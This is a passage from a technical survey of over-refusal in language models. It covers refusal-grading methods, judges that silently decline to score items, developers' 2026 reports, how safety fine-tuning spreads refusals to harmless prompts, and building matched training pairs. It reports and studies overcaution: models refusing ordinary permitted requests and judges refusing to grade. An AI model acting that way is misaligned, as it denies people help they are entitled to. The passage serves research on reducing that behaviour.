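| Model | Safe: by hand | Safe: phrases | Safe: GPT-4 | Unsafe: by hand | Unsafe: phrases | Unsafe: GPT-4 |
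|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original instructions | 59.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 85.0% |
| Llama 2, no instructions | 29.6% | 26.8% | 16.0% | 100% | 95.5% | 73.0% |
| Mistral, no instructions | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0% | 36.0% | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| Mistral, safety instruction | 18.8% | 15.2% | 9.6% | 96.5% | 67.0% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 13.2% | 6.4% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 88.0% |

Both automatic methods missed refusals in nearly every row. Phrase matching also made the opposite mistake, counting GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". Röttger and colleagues conclude that the automatic methods preserve the ranking of the models, but this holds only for the safe prompts. On the unsafe prompts, GPT-4's labels ranked GPT-4 above Llama 2 with its original instructions, while the hand labels put Llama 2 marginally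 ahead.

Phrase lists also miss refusals in unfamiliar wording. When Menezes and colleagues reread six answers that their phrase matcher had counted as safety failures, they found four refusals and one real failure, and left the sixth unclassified. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page also uses phrase matching to score answers, but it keeps their full text so that others can regrade them with a judge.

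Pu and colleagues combined phrase matching, for the obvious refusals, with GPT-4o-mini, for the rest. They checked 500 answers by hand, half of them to harmful prompts. Of the answers that the system marked as refusals, 94% were refusals, and it found 91% of the real ones. This accuracy is good, but the errors can still distort low refusal rates. If half of the checked answers were refusals, the figures imply that the system wrongly flags about 6% of answers that aren't refusals. For a model that refuses 5% of harmless prompts, it would find most of those refusals and add about as many false ones, giving a measured rate of about 10%. A team whose model seldom refuses should therefore read all the flagged answers.

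Partial refusals are harder to score because people disagree about whether they are mistakes. Asked how to kill time at an airport, Llama 2 declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to pass the time. Röttger and colleagues report such answers separately, and counting them as refusals changes which model better distinguishes unsafe from safe prompts. When only full refusals count, the gap between refusal rates on unsafe and safe prompts is 83.5 points for Llama 2 without instructions and 77.9 for Mistral with its safety instruction. When partial refusals also count, Mistral leads by 77.7 to 70.4.

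*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses OR-Bench's three labels, which are direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal, and counts both kinds of refusal as errors on harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues instead give credit for "safe partial compliance", an answer that acknowledges a safety concern and leaves out harmful details but still tries to help. Their useful safety rate is:

- for harmful prompts, (direct refusals + safe partial answers) / all answers
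- for harmless prompts, (full answers + safe partial answers) / all answers

A safe partial answer counts as a success on both halves of the benchmark. This rewards a sensible response to an ambiguous request, but it also lets a new trivial policy win. A model would score 100% on both halves if it gave every prompt a cautious overview, even a question about killing time. Zhang and colleagues also publish the share of full answers, which would expose such a model. On harmless prompts, Llama 3.1 405B had a useful safety rate of 74.6% but a full-answer rate of only 56.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.7% and 87.5%, respectively.

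A judge may also refuse to give a verdict. In October 2026, Menezes and colleagues found that their judge, a Claude model, would not score two of the six safety items in a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, whatever answer it was given. The provider's interface returned each refusal as a normal response, not an error. The scoring program dropped the two items and averaged the other four without a warning. A search of the project's records showed the same problem in all eight of the project's earlier reports that used this test.

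In such a small sample, the missing items can change the average considerably. Menezes and colleagues' model averaged 9.00 out of 10 on the four items that received scores. Depending on the two missing scores, its average over all six could be anywhere from 6.3 to 9.3. A competing model averaged 9.75, with a possible range of 6.8 to 9.8. The judge dropped the same items for every model, so the models were compared on equal terms, but the comparison excluded the prompts most objectionable to the judge.

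Over-refusal rates are vulnerable to the same problem, because a judge may decline to score the prompts that the tested model refuses. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* calculates the rate as the share of scored prompts labeled as refusals, which excludes unscored prompts. Suppose a judge receives 214 prompts, labels 20 as refusals, and declines to score 14. The reported rate is 20/200, or 10%, but the real rate is between 9.3% and 15.9%, depending on how many of the unscored prompts were refused. Publishing the number of unscored prompts lets readers work out this range. Röttger and colleagues reported that GPT-4 refused to classify 11 very harmful answers, which they counted as full compliance.

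### What developers report about their 2026 models

Developers usually publish a system card describing a new model's tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and GPT-6 Astra does better on both than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI also says the new model is less likely to refuse harmless requests or attach excessive caveats. The company builds its main safety tests from difficult, realistic conversations that earlier models handled badly. It warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic and that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because the prompts, policies and graders change.

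With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from training the model to refuse to training it to give "safe completions", answers that are as helpful as safety allows. A test that labels every answer as either a refusal or compliance would misjudge many of these.

Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, published in September, reports that the model rarely over-refused benign requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Low over-refusal is less impressive when a model is also more willing to answer harmful requests.

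A low over-refusal rate on these tests doesn't guarantee a low rate for users, because a product's added safeguards can block harmless requests too. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic ran its harmlessness tests on Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive safeguards, and acknowledges that Fable's will block some harmless uses. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the 5.2 versions, which are again one model with different safeguards.

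How often the safeguards trigger depends heavily on the sample. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic estimated that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, counting sessions with harmful requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing company Vals AI. The figures are compatible because most sessions have nothing to do with biology or hacking.

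Testers also disagreed about whether to count answers from Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that responds when the safeguards block a request. Artificial Analysis included those answers in its scores. Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure. Both approaches are reasonable, but including the answers measures the help users receive, while treating refusals as failures measures the help Fable itself provides.

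### Saturated and leaked test sets

An over-refusal benchmark stops being useful for comparing the best models once they refuse only a few percent of its prompts. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, or 6.4%. If those prompts were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 10%, so a model that refused 5% might not be any better.

Designers respond by selecting harder prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) picks prompts near the boundary between safe and unsafe in a model's internal representations. Llama 2 models refused few prompts from the general OR-Bench pool but far more of these boundary prompts, while DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate differed much less between the two sets.

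Selecting prompts because certain models refused them makes those models look worse than others. Menezes and colleagues found that their model and Tucano2-qwen each refused 17 of 184 harmless prompts, with no prompts in common. A "hard" test made from the first model's 17 refusals would give that model an over-refusal rate of 100% and Tucano2-qwen a rate of 0%, although their rates on the full set are identical. The same effect can make a new model look better than it is on a test that its developer built from older models' failures.

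Leakage occurs when the training data contain the test prompts or close copies of them. XSTest is public and small, and its borderline prompts are the kind a team would want for training. Suppose a model still refuses 30% of unfamiliar borderline prompts but has learned to answer the half of XSTest's borderline prompts that were in its training data. It will refuse only 15% of the borderline prompts in XSTest. A study that trains on XSTest prompts should remove them from the test and report how many test prompts remain.

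An ordinary search for copied text can miss this overlap. Menezes and colleagues looked for runs of 13 words shared between their training data and their benchmarks, and found none in the safety or over-refusal tests. But many XSTest prompts are shorter than 13 words, so this search would miss even exact copies of them. A search for whole prompts would find exact copies but miss close variants, such as a training prompt about killing a Linux process when the test prompt is about killing a Python process. To test whether a model has learned more than a list of exceptions, a team can keep whole types of prompt, or every prompt containing certain alarming words, out of the training data.

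An over-refusal evaluation should also include prompts that someone other than the training data's creators made by a different method. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on FalseReject data, its useful safety rate rose from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's own harmless test prompts, but only from 45% to 65% on the hard OR-Bench prompts.

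## Why training on refusals makes models refuse harmless requests

Anthropic ran into over-refusal in 2022, when it used human preferences to train an assistant to be both helpful and harmless. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the two kinds of comparisons Anthropic collected. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful behavior (called red-teaming) and picked the more harmful answer, so training treated the other one as better. The first batch of data contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

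### Labels that favored evasion

Each conversation continued from the answer the worker picked, so the red-teaming conversations got worse as they went on. After the first turn, the model could not learn from them how to reply skillfully to a harmful request. Anthropic wanted its assistant to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. But the data mostly showed what to avoid, and a model can avoid all of it by replying "I can't answer that".

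The scores during reinforcement learning fit this account. On red-teaming prompts, the policy's harmlessness scores reached the top end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores on ordinary prompts stayed well within the usual range. Anthropic concluded that it had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Some of its policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

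The KL penalty did little to prevent this. Anthropic set β to 0.001, and the divergence was usually below 100, so the penalty took less than 0.1 points off the score. By the formula for the best policy, a lead of only 0.01 points multiplies a refusal's odds by e^10, or about 22,000. Training stops long before that optimum, but not because of the penalty. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

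In a separate experiment to isolate the effect of the data on the reward model, Anthropic trained some reward models only on helpfulness comparisons and others only on red-teaming comparisons, using 42,000 comparisons for each model. Both kinds of model scored far below chance on the comparisons they weren't trained on. A reward model that had learned nothing about helpfulness would have picked the more helpful answer half the time, so the red-teaming data had taught the models trained on it a preference that was wrong for ordinary requests.

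This is close to a controlled test of leaving out helpfulness data, because only the mixture changed. However, it measures how a reward model ranks existing answers, not how often a policy refuses. To measure refusal rates, a team would have to train two policies from the same starting model, on the same prompts and for the same number of steps, and remove the helpfulness comparisons from the data for only one policy's reward model.

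### Changing the labeler's instructions

*Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's follow-up, attributes the evasiveness to crowdworkers who had rewarded it. The earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after a single objectionable message it could give evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. In the new tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent answer when two were equally harmless. Under this instruction, the harmlessness score of an assistant trained on the old kind of human labels fell during the later stages of training.

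Anthropic suspects that the score fell because the assistant was becoming more evasive. A second measurement supports this. Anthropic trained a model to predict how people would rate a conversation's harmfulness from 0 to 4, and by that measure the assistant became less harmful during training. Since raters also liked it less, they probably disliked something other than harmfulness.

Anthropic had also switched to a different supplier of workers since the 2022 study, which makes scores from the two papers hard to compare. But the switch can't easily explain the decline during training, because the new workers rated both the early and late versions.

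For its new assistant, Anthropic replaced human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model. The labeling model compared two answers using a written principle, such as choosing the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive".

The answers changed along with the labelers, so this result doesn't show that language models label better than people. The new answers came from a model that Anthropic had already trained to discuss sensitive topics instead of shutting them down, so the pairs seldom included a blunt refusal that could win. With too much training, the new assistant also developed a different trivial behavior, adding stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to red-teaming prompts.

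Overconfident labels made such extremes worse. When the labeling model reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave nearly every preferred answer a probability close to 100%, and the assistants trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 60% sets a target score gap between the preferred answer and the other of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, while a label of 99.9% sets a target of 6.9 points.

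Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) test the instructions more cleanly in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They trained two preference models on the same questions and pairs of answers, mostly about whether an AI wants things such as power or survival. The labeling model applied principles written for those specific traits to label the pairs for the first preference model, and judged which answer was best for humanity to label them for the second. The second preference model did better on 438 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Only the principles differed, so the improvement must have come from the labels.

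That experiment tested preference models and didn't count refusals. Kundu and colleagues then compared two finished assistants, but they had used human helpfulness comparisons to train both, so that comparison can't show what happens without such data.

### How refusal spreads from one prompt to another

Labels that favor evasion explain why refusals win on dangerous prompts, but not why models also refuse harmless ones. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this over-refusal in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce example answers and sees no rejected ones. They trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals, so refusals made up less than 5% of the data.

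The two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, then responded safely to well over 90% of harmful prompts, and the small Qwen2.5-1.5B did so for 72%. The three models also refused 21% to 34% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 28% to 66% of those in OR-Bench, but only 6% to 13% of those in CoCoNot.

In the smallest model, refusal became more likely even on questions it still answered. Lu and colleagues added up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases. For a question about how hurricanes form, the total reached about 10% during the early and middle stages of training. The figure is rough because the list has overlapping phrases and includes openings as short as "No,". The smallest model showed a similar rise across 300 ordinary prompts, so the effect was not limited to the hurricane question. In the two larger models, the total for that question barely moved.

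To explain the spread, Lu and colleagues use an approximation for how one training step on prompt x changes the model's output on another prompt x′:

Δ log π(y|x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′,x) · G(x,y)

Here η is the step size. G(x,y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw output scores on x, which determines the direction the step pushes them. K(x′,x) is the product of the gradients of the model's outputs on the two prompts with respect to its weights, and it is large when weight changes that affect the output on one prompt also affect the output on the other. A(x′) converts changes in the raw scores on x′ into changes in log-probability. If K is large, training the model to refuse x also makes it refuse x′.

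A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose a single score determines how likely a model is to refuse a prompt, and when training changes the score for one prompt, the score for another changes by that amount times the similarity between them. The model initially refuses each prompt 2% of the time. Training it to refuse a harmful prompt raises that prompt's score by 5 points and its refusal rate to 75%. A borderline prompt with a similarity of 0.8 to the harmful one gains 4 points, which raises its refusal rate to 53%. A recipe request with a similarity of 0.1 gains half a point, which raises its refusal rate to only about 3%.

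Adding the borderline prompt with a helpful answer lowers that prompt's score, but it also lowers the harmful prompt's score. If one step adds a point to the harmful prompt's score and another takes a point off the borderline prompt's score, the net changes are +0.2 and −0.2. The gap between the scores grows only a fifth as fast as it would if the prompts had nothing in common.

Lu and colleagues estimated the gradient similarities between 25 harmful, 25 borderline and 25 ordinary prompts, using only the first token of the response, which largely determines whether the model refuses. The similarity between harmful and borderline prompts was high from the start and changed little during fine-tuning. This fits the explanation that gradient similarity contributes to over-refusal, but there were too few prompts to establish how much it contributes.

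### Separating the prompts before training on refusals

If refusals spread to safe prompts because the model represents them similarly to harmful ones, reducing that similarity before fine-tuning should help. Lu and colleagues do this with a short stage called discernment via contrastive refinement (DCR), which uses 500 harmful prompts and the 250 safe prompts from XSTest, without answers. At a middle layer of the model, DCR pulls the representations within each group together and pushes the two groups apart, with the most force on the pairs that are hardest to separate. The later layers stay frozen, and the stage takes less than a minute.

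The fairest comparison is with a model that saw the same XSTest prompts during fine-tuning. The table leaves out XSTest results because both methods used XSTest prompts for training.

| Model | Training | CoCoNot answered | OR-Bench answered | OKTest answered | PHTest answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard | 88% | 72% | 75% | 75% | 72% |
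| | XSTest prompts added | 90% | 69% | 76% | 75% | 77% |
| | DCR first | 98% | 83% | 86% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 87% | 34% | 87% | 80% | 95% |
| | XSTest prompts added | 89% | 53% | 85% | 83% | 95% |
| | DCR first | 96% | 71% | 94% | 91% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | Standard | 94% | 59% | 89% | 85% | 93% |
| | XSTest prompts added | 96% | 59% | 87% | 85% | 91% |
| | DCR first | 99% | 85% | 92% | 90% | 91% |

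DCR improved every over-refusal result and lowered safety by at most two points. The 83% for the smallest model on OR-Bench is uncertain because the paper gives 93% for the same setting elsewhere, but either figure is better than both alternatives.

Adding the XSTest prompts to the fine-tuning data had surprisingly little effect on how many of those same prompts the models answered. The share rose from 73% to 75%, from 66% to 74%, and from 79% to 84%. This is roughly what one would expect if the effects of the helpful examples and the refusals mostly cancel, although 250 helpful examples may also have been too few to offset 1,000 refusals.

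DCR has some drawbacks. When a language model judged pairs of answers, the larger DCR models beat the standard models only 46% of the time. Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%. More separation is not always better, since training the smallest model for five passes over the contrastive data instead of three also lowered the quality of its answers.

The case for DCR rests on these results and on the measured drop in similarity between harmful and borderline prompts. Lu and colleagues also try to prove that pushing the representations apart must reduce gradient similarity, but the proof has an error. Its upper bound on the similarity can be negative when two representations point in opposite directions, even though the similarity is a matrix norm and can't be negative.

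### Leaving out the refusal phrase

Over-refusal also depends on how the refusals are written. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal into a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a reason, such as that counterfeiting money is illegal and carries severe penalties. They fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, with refusals containing only the phrase, only the reason, or both. They repeated the experiment with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples.

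Training on reasons alone gave the fewest false refusals for all four models at every size. The table shows how often each model failed to answer 550 harmless prompts from XSTest and OKTest, first with 256 safety examples and then with 2,048.

| Model | Phrase only | Phrase and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% → 82% | 60% → 66% | 35% → 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% → 57% | 48% → 52% | 24% → 34% |
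| Gemma 2 9B | 46% → 61% | 52% → 57% | 32% → 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58% → 81% | 53% → 63% | 29% → 44% |

Models trained on the reasons alone still failed on at least a quarter of harmless prompts in nearly every case. On one of the two sets of harmful prompts, they also complied slightly more often than models trained on both the phrase and the reason, up to 12% of the time compared with at most 6%. The two kinds of model did about equally well on harder prompts designed to get around safety training.

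The benefit of giving a reason remained when Kim and Kim cut each reason to its first sentence, about the length of a stock phrase, so length doesn't explain it. Models of up to 72 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The content of the reason also mattered. The Llama model answered 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts when the reason named the requested act, and 66% when it referred to "this kind of behavior".

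The harm seems to come partly from starting every safety response in the same way. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before each reason, the Llama model answered only 44% of XSTest's harmless prompts. It answered 39% when a refusal phrase came first and 71% with the reason alone. Moving the refusal phrase to the end of the response raised the 39% to 60%, and using 15 differently worded refusals raised it to 55%, although varied wording did not improve Gemma's result.

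Gradient similarity plausibly explains why this happens. If every safety example begins with the same words, they all raise the probability of the same first token, and the effect accumulates on any prompt that resembles the harmful ones. Reasons for refusing begin in many different ways, so their gradients are less similar.

A model can also learn to associate refusal with a single word. In one experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal phrase only to the roughly 51 training examples that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the Llama model's rate of answering harmless requests containing it fell from 88% to 72%. Its rates for "drug", "kill" and "steal" hardly changed, though the rate for "money" also dropped.

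Gradient similarity can't fully explain the effect, however, because it also appeared without any training. Kim and Kim placed a few sample conversations in the prompt of an untuned Llama model. The model answered 81% of XSTest's harmless prompts when the safety samples gave only reasons, and 52% when they also contained refusal phrases. Since its weights never changed, the model must have picked up the pattern from the samples.

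These figures depend on a strict judge. Kim and Kim used a Llama model that counted a response to a harmless prompt as a refusal if it contained any apology or ethical warning, even if the response went on to help. This rule probably widens the gap between the methods, because a model trained on apologies may apologize and then answer. But a lenient judge can miss evasive answers. Human readers judged that the reason-only model had answered 58% of the OKTest prompts. The strict judge put the figure at 60%, while the same Llama model with looser instructions put it at 75%.

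Kim and Kim wrote the looser instructions to detect compliance with harmful requests, so any attempt to help, however vague, counted as compliance. A team that used them to label preference data might fail to mark evasive answers as worse. The same model came within two points of the human figure with one set of instructions and was 17 points off with the other, so in this case the instructions mattered more than whether the labeler was a person or a machine. But Kim and Kim's judge classified single responses, and a judge that compares two answers could behave differently.

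### What carries over to preference training

Anthropic's results come from preference training, while those of Lu and colleagues and of Kim and Kim come from supervised fine-tuning or from examples in a prompt. The same spread through gradient similarity should occur in preference training, because reward models and DPO policies also learn by gradient steps. A reward model that learns to score refusals highly on harmful prompts will tend to do the same on prompts with similar gradients. DPO may make this worse because it also lowers the probability of the rejected answer. If that answer complied with a harmful request, the model may also become less likely to comply with similar but harmless requests.

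The finding about stock phrases probably also applies to DPO when the phrase appears only in the chosen answers, as it does in a typical refusal pair. For example, if only the chosen answers began with "Thank you for asking!", DPO would make that opening more likely, just as supervised fine-tuning does. A neutral opening that both answers share should do no harm, because it adds the same amount to both implicit scores and cancels out.

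Ordinary data protects less against over-refusal in preference training than in supervised fine-tuning. The 20,000 ordinary examples that Lu and colleagues used in supervised fine-tuning all taught the model to answer, which directly made refusal less likely on those prompts. An ordinary preference pair usually contains two attempts to answer, and the label only marks which is better. A reward model can learn a lot about good answers from 20,000 such pairs without learning that a refusal would have been worse than either. To teach it that, the dataset needs harmless prompts where the rejected response is a refusal.

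## Writing matched pairs that reward telling harmful from harmless

A harmless prompt whose rejected answer is a refusal is most useful when it closely resembles a harmful prompt for which refusal is the preferred answer, because the model then can't use topic alone to decide when to refuse. To write matched prompts, a team starts with a harmful prompt, removes only what makes it harmful, and checks that the result is harmless. The team then writes a good and a bad answer to each prompt and checks the labels and style.

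### Removing only what makes a request harmful

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, automate the first steps by having GPT-4o list the harmless events in a harmful prompt and then rewrite the prompt, keeping those events and changing as little as possible. For example, a prompt about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office becomes one about how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They call such a rewrite a refusal trigger, because training on the harmful prompt can teach a model to refuse the harmless content too. Even a phrase like "Can you help me" can become part of a trigger.

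The two cabinet prompts share a topic, so together they work against a policy that refuses anything about filing cabinets. They don't work against a policy that refuses alarming words, because GPT-4o took out "break into" and "steal". It also added "legally", which a policy could learn to treat as a password. A better match keeps the alarming words in both prompts:

- Harmful: "How do I break into a locked filing cabinet at work? It's my coworker's, and I want to read her files."
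- Harmless: "How do I break into a locked filing cabinet at work? It's mine, and I've lost the key."

Now only the second sentence distinguishes the harmful prompt from the harmless one. A policy could also learn to comply whenever a prompt mentions a lost key, so some harmful prompts elsewhere in the dataset should mention one, and some should contain no alarming words.

Such cues are easy to introduce. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) generates pairs of prompts about the same political subject, one asking for information and the other for propaganda or one-sided persuasion. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what part the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one tells the model to condemn the agency's conduct as malicious. In both pairs printed in the paper, the harmless prompt is a question that starts with "What" and the harmful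 one is a command. If the rest of the data looks like this, a policy can win by answering questions and refusing commands. Adding harmless commands ("Summarize the policy") and harmful questions would prevent that.

### Verifying that the result is harmless

Xue and colleagues send each rewrite to GPT-4o and keep it if GPT-4o answers. If not, they repeat the extraction with a different random seed. This check is easy to run, but it measures whether GPT-4o answers a prompt, which isn't the same as whether the prompt is harmless. If GPT-4o wrongly refuses some harmless prompts, the check discards the ones that are hardest for models.

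López-Ávila and colleagues ran two checks on FakeHarm, a set of harmless prompts that put alarming terms in innocent contexts, such as morphine in academic chemistry. A classifier rejected 157 of 12,175 prompts as harmful, then another 63 because the model's response was not a proper answer.

Neither check looks for false premises. The second harmless political prompt in the paper asks about the effects of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan, which never happened. An answer that invents effects would pass both checks, and if it became the chosen answer, training would reward the model for making things up. Somebody should read at least a sample of the prompts and answers.

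People also disagree with automatic labels about which prompts deserve an answer. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of safety prompts at OpenAI that both people and an automatic system labeled. People agreed with 90% of the automatic labels that called for a firm refusal, but with only 85% of those that called for an answer. Only a written policy can settle some disagreements. Nobody can verify from the prompt who owns the filing cabinet, for example, so the second prompt is harmless only if the policy is to take the user's word when a lie would do little damage.

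### Writing two answers with opposite winners

For the filing cabinet, the same two answers can serve both prompts:

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I break into a locked filing cabinet at work? It's my coworker's, and I want to read her files." | "The files in that cabinet may be private, so I'd leave it locked and ask your office manager who is allowed to open it." | "Look for a code stamped on the face of the lock. The manufacturer or a locksmith can usually cut a new key from it." |
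| "How do I break into a locked filing cabinet at work? It's mine, and I've lost the key." | "Look for a code stamped on the face of the lock. The manufacturer or a locksmith can usually cut a new key from it." | "The files in that cabinet may be private, so I'd leave it locked and ask your office manager who is allowed to open it." |

Always refusing, always answering, and refusing whenever "break into" appears each win only one of these pairs. Both answers are 24 words long and have no formatting, so a policy can't use length or layout to choose between them.

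No rule that ignores the prompt can rank both pairs correctly. Let r(R) be the score that such a rule gives the refusal and r(A) the score it gives the answer. The first pair requires r(R) > r(A), and the second requires r(A) > r(R). Without the prompt, a reward model does best by scoring them equally, which leaves a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on each pair. A reward model that uses the prompt can bring both losses close to zero.

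This exact swap works only when the same advice is fine for one user and harmful for another. Someone who asks a factual question about refugee policy doesn't want a propaganda speech, so the harmful political prompt needs its own rejected answer. The team should then match the answers in length, layout and tone, and run the response-only baseline on style features to check whether the matching worked. The team also needs many such pairs on many subjects, because gradient similarity makes the two halves of a pair partly cancel each other's effect.

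Who writes the answers matters too. López-Ávila and colleagues first used harmless prompts with answers from another dataset, then replaced those answers with ones that the model being trained had written and a classifier had checked. The over-refusal rate on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one setup and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another, while unsafe responses increased modestly. The change of author may not explain the whole drop, because the classifier checked only the new answers.

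Refusals can be hard to collect. When López-Ávila and colleagues instructed their model to refuse harmful political prompts, 8,009 of the 40,293 prompts had no usable refusal after one attempt. Dropping them would have removed a fifth of the data, possibly including the most difficult prompts. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 79. They also tried pasting in neutral refusals from other prompts, which is quicker but repeats the same wording across the dataset.

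### Matched prompts compared with general data

To find out whether refusal triggers cause over-refusal, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had lost its safety training, then tested it on the harmless rewrites and on three levels of paraphrase. Level 1 changes only the wording. Level 2 may drop one entity, event or action, and in the cabinet example it drops "legally". Level 3 may drop any number of them, and in the same example it removes the cabinet, leaving only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office. The table shows the share of each that the model refused.

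| Harmless prompts | Before training | Trained on refusals only | General data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewrites | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The model trained on refusals alone refused nearly everything, so we can learn little about resemblance from the middle column. In the last column, which is more informative, the general data had 80% of the weight in the loss. The model still refused most of the original rewrites, but its refusal rate fell to 45% as the prompts became less like the training examples. Llama 2's refusal rate fell similarly, from 67% to 32%, after training on refusals that began with a few compliant words. Xue and colleagues also found that, in Llama 2's internal representations, the ordinary requests it refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it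 answered.

They then replaced the general data, about 22,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, with only 248 examples made from the triggers. The table shows the results for Llama 3 and a similar version of Qwen2.5. The first five rows show the share of harmless prompts refused, and the last three show the share of harmful prompts not refused. Lower is better in every row.

| Test | Llama 3: before | General | Matched | Qwen2.5: before | General | Matched |
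|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, ordinary requests | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 3.3% | 43.3% | 15.0% |
| GSM8K, school math | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 30.4% | 0% |
| SQL-1K, database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% | 0% | 74.1% | 0.8% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% | 6% | 90% | 75% |
| OR-Bench, hard prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 10.4% | 99.6% | 51.6% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 90.7% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
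| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80% | 0% | 3% | 78% | 0% | 1% |
| HEx-PHI, harmful | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 3.6% |

Models trained on the matched examples did far better on harmless prompts with about a ninetieth of the data, but let through a few percent more harmful ones. They still refused many harmless prompts on the two tests where those prompts most resemble harmful ones. Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the level before training, but their figures for these two models contradict this. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, for the remaining refusals is that GPT-4o removed the alarming words from the training prompts, so the models had no examples of harmless prompts that contain them.

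The comparison probably overstates the benefit of matching, because the model trained on general data did unusually badly. It refused 96% of school math problems after training on 22,000 helpful answers, while the models that Lu, Xu and colleagues trained on a similar mixture still answered most of XSTest's harmless prompts. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by matching phrases, which can overcount or undercount them.

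Their best evidence for close matching comes from another experiment, in which they made the harmless training examples from the paraphrases. Llama 3 refused 21% of the Koala prompts after training on the original rewrites, 55% after training on Level 2 paraphrases and 60% after Level 3. The Level 3 examples were therefore no better than general data, although they came from the same harmful prompts.

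Safety fell more in reinforcement learning, which is closer to preference training. Llama 3 failed to refuse 8% of SORRY-Bench's harmful prompts with general data and 25% with matched data. Its refusals of the hard OR-Bench prompts fell from 98% to 57%. None of these experiments used preference pairs, so they support matching the prompts but can't show how well a pair with a rejected refusal works.

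### Matched prompts within a single topic

López-Ávila and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 32,405 refusals of their harmful political prompts, with and without 4,986 harmless counterparts. On the harmless prompts, training kept the model's output close to that of a frozen copy of the original. On 1,539 new pairs, adding the counterparts reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2% (about 443 fewer) and refusals of harmful prompts from 91.9% to 87.7% (about 64 fewer).

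The gain on harmless prompts is much larger than the differences between two training runs with different random seeds, which reached 6.5 points. The loss on harmful prompts is less certain, since those rates differed by up to 3.1 points between seeds. But the same generator wrote the training and test pairs, so part of the gain could come from distinguishing questions from commands.

López-Ávila and colleagues also rebuilt the harmless half using a classifier that removed refusals. This brought no significant further gain. The classifier probably had little to remove, since the original Qwen3-8B refused only 2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. A team whose starting model already refuses too many harmless prompts would have more reason to check.

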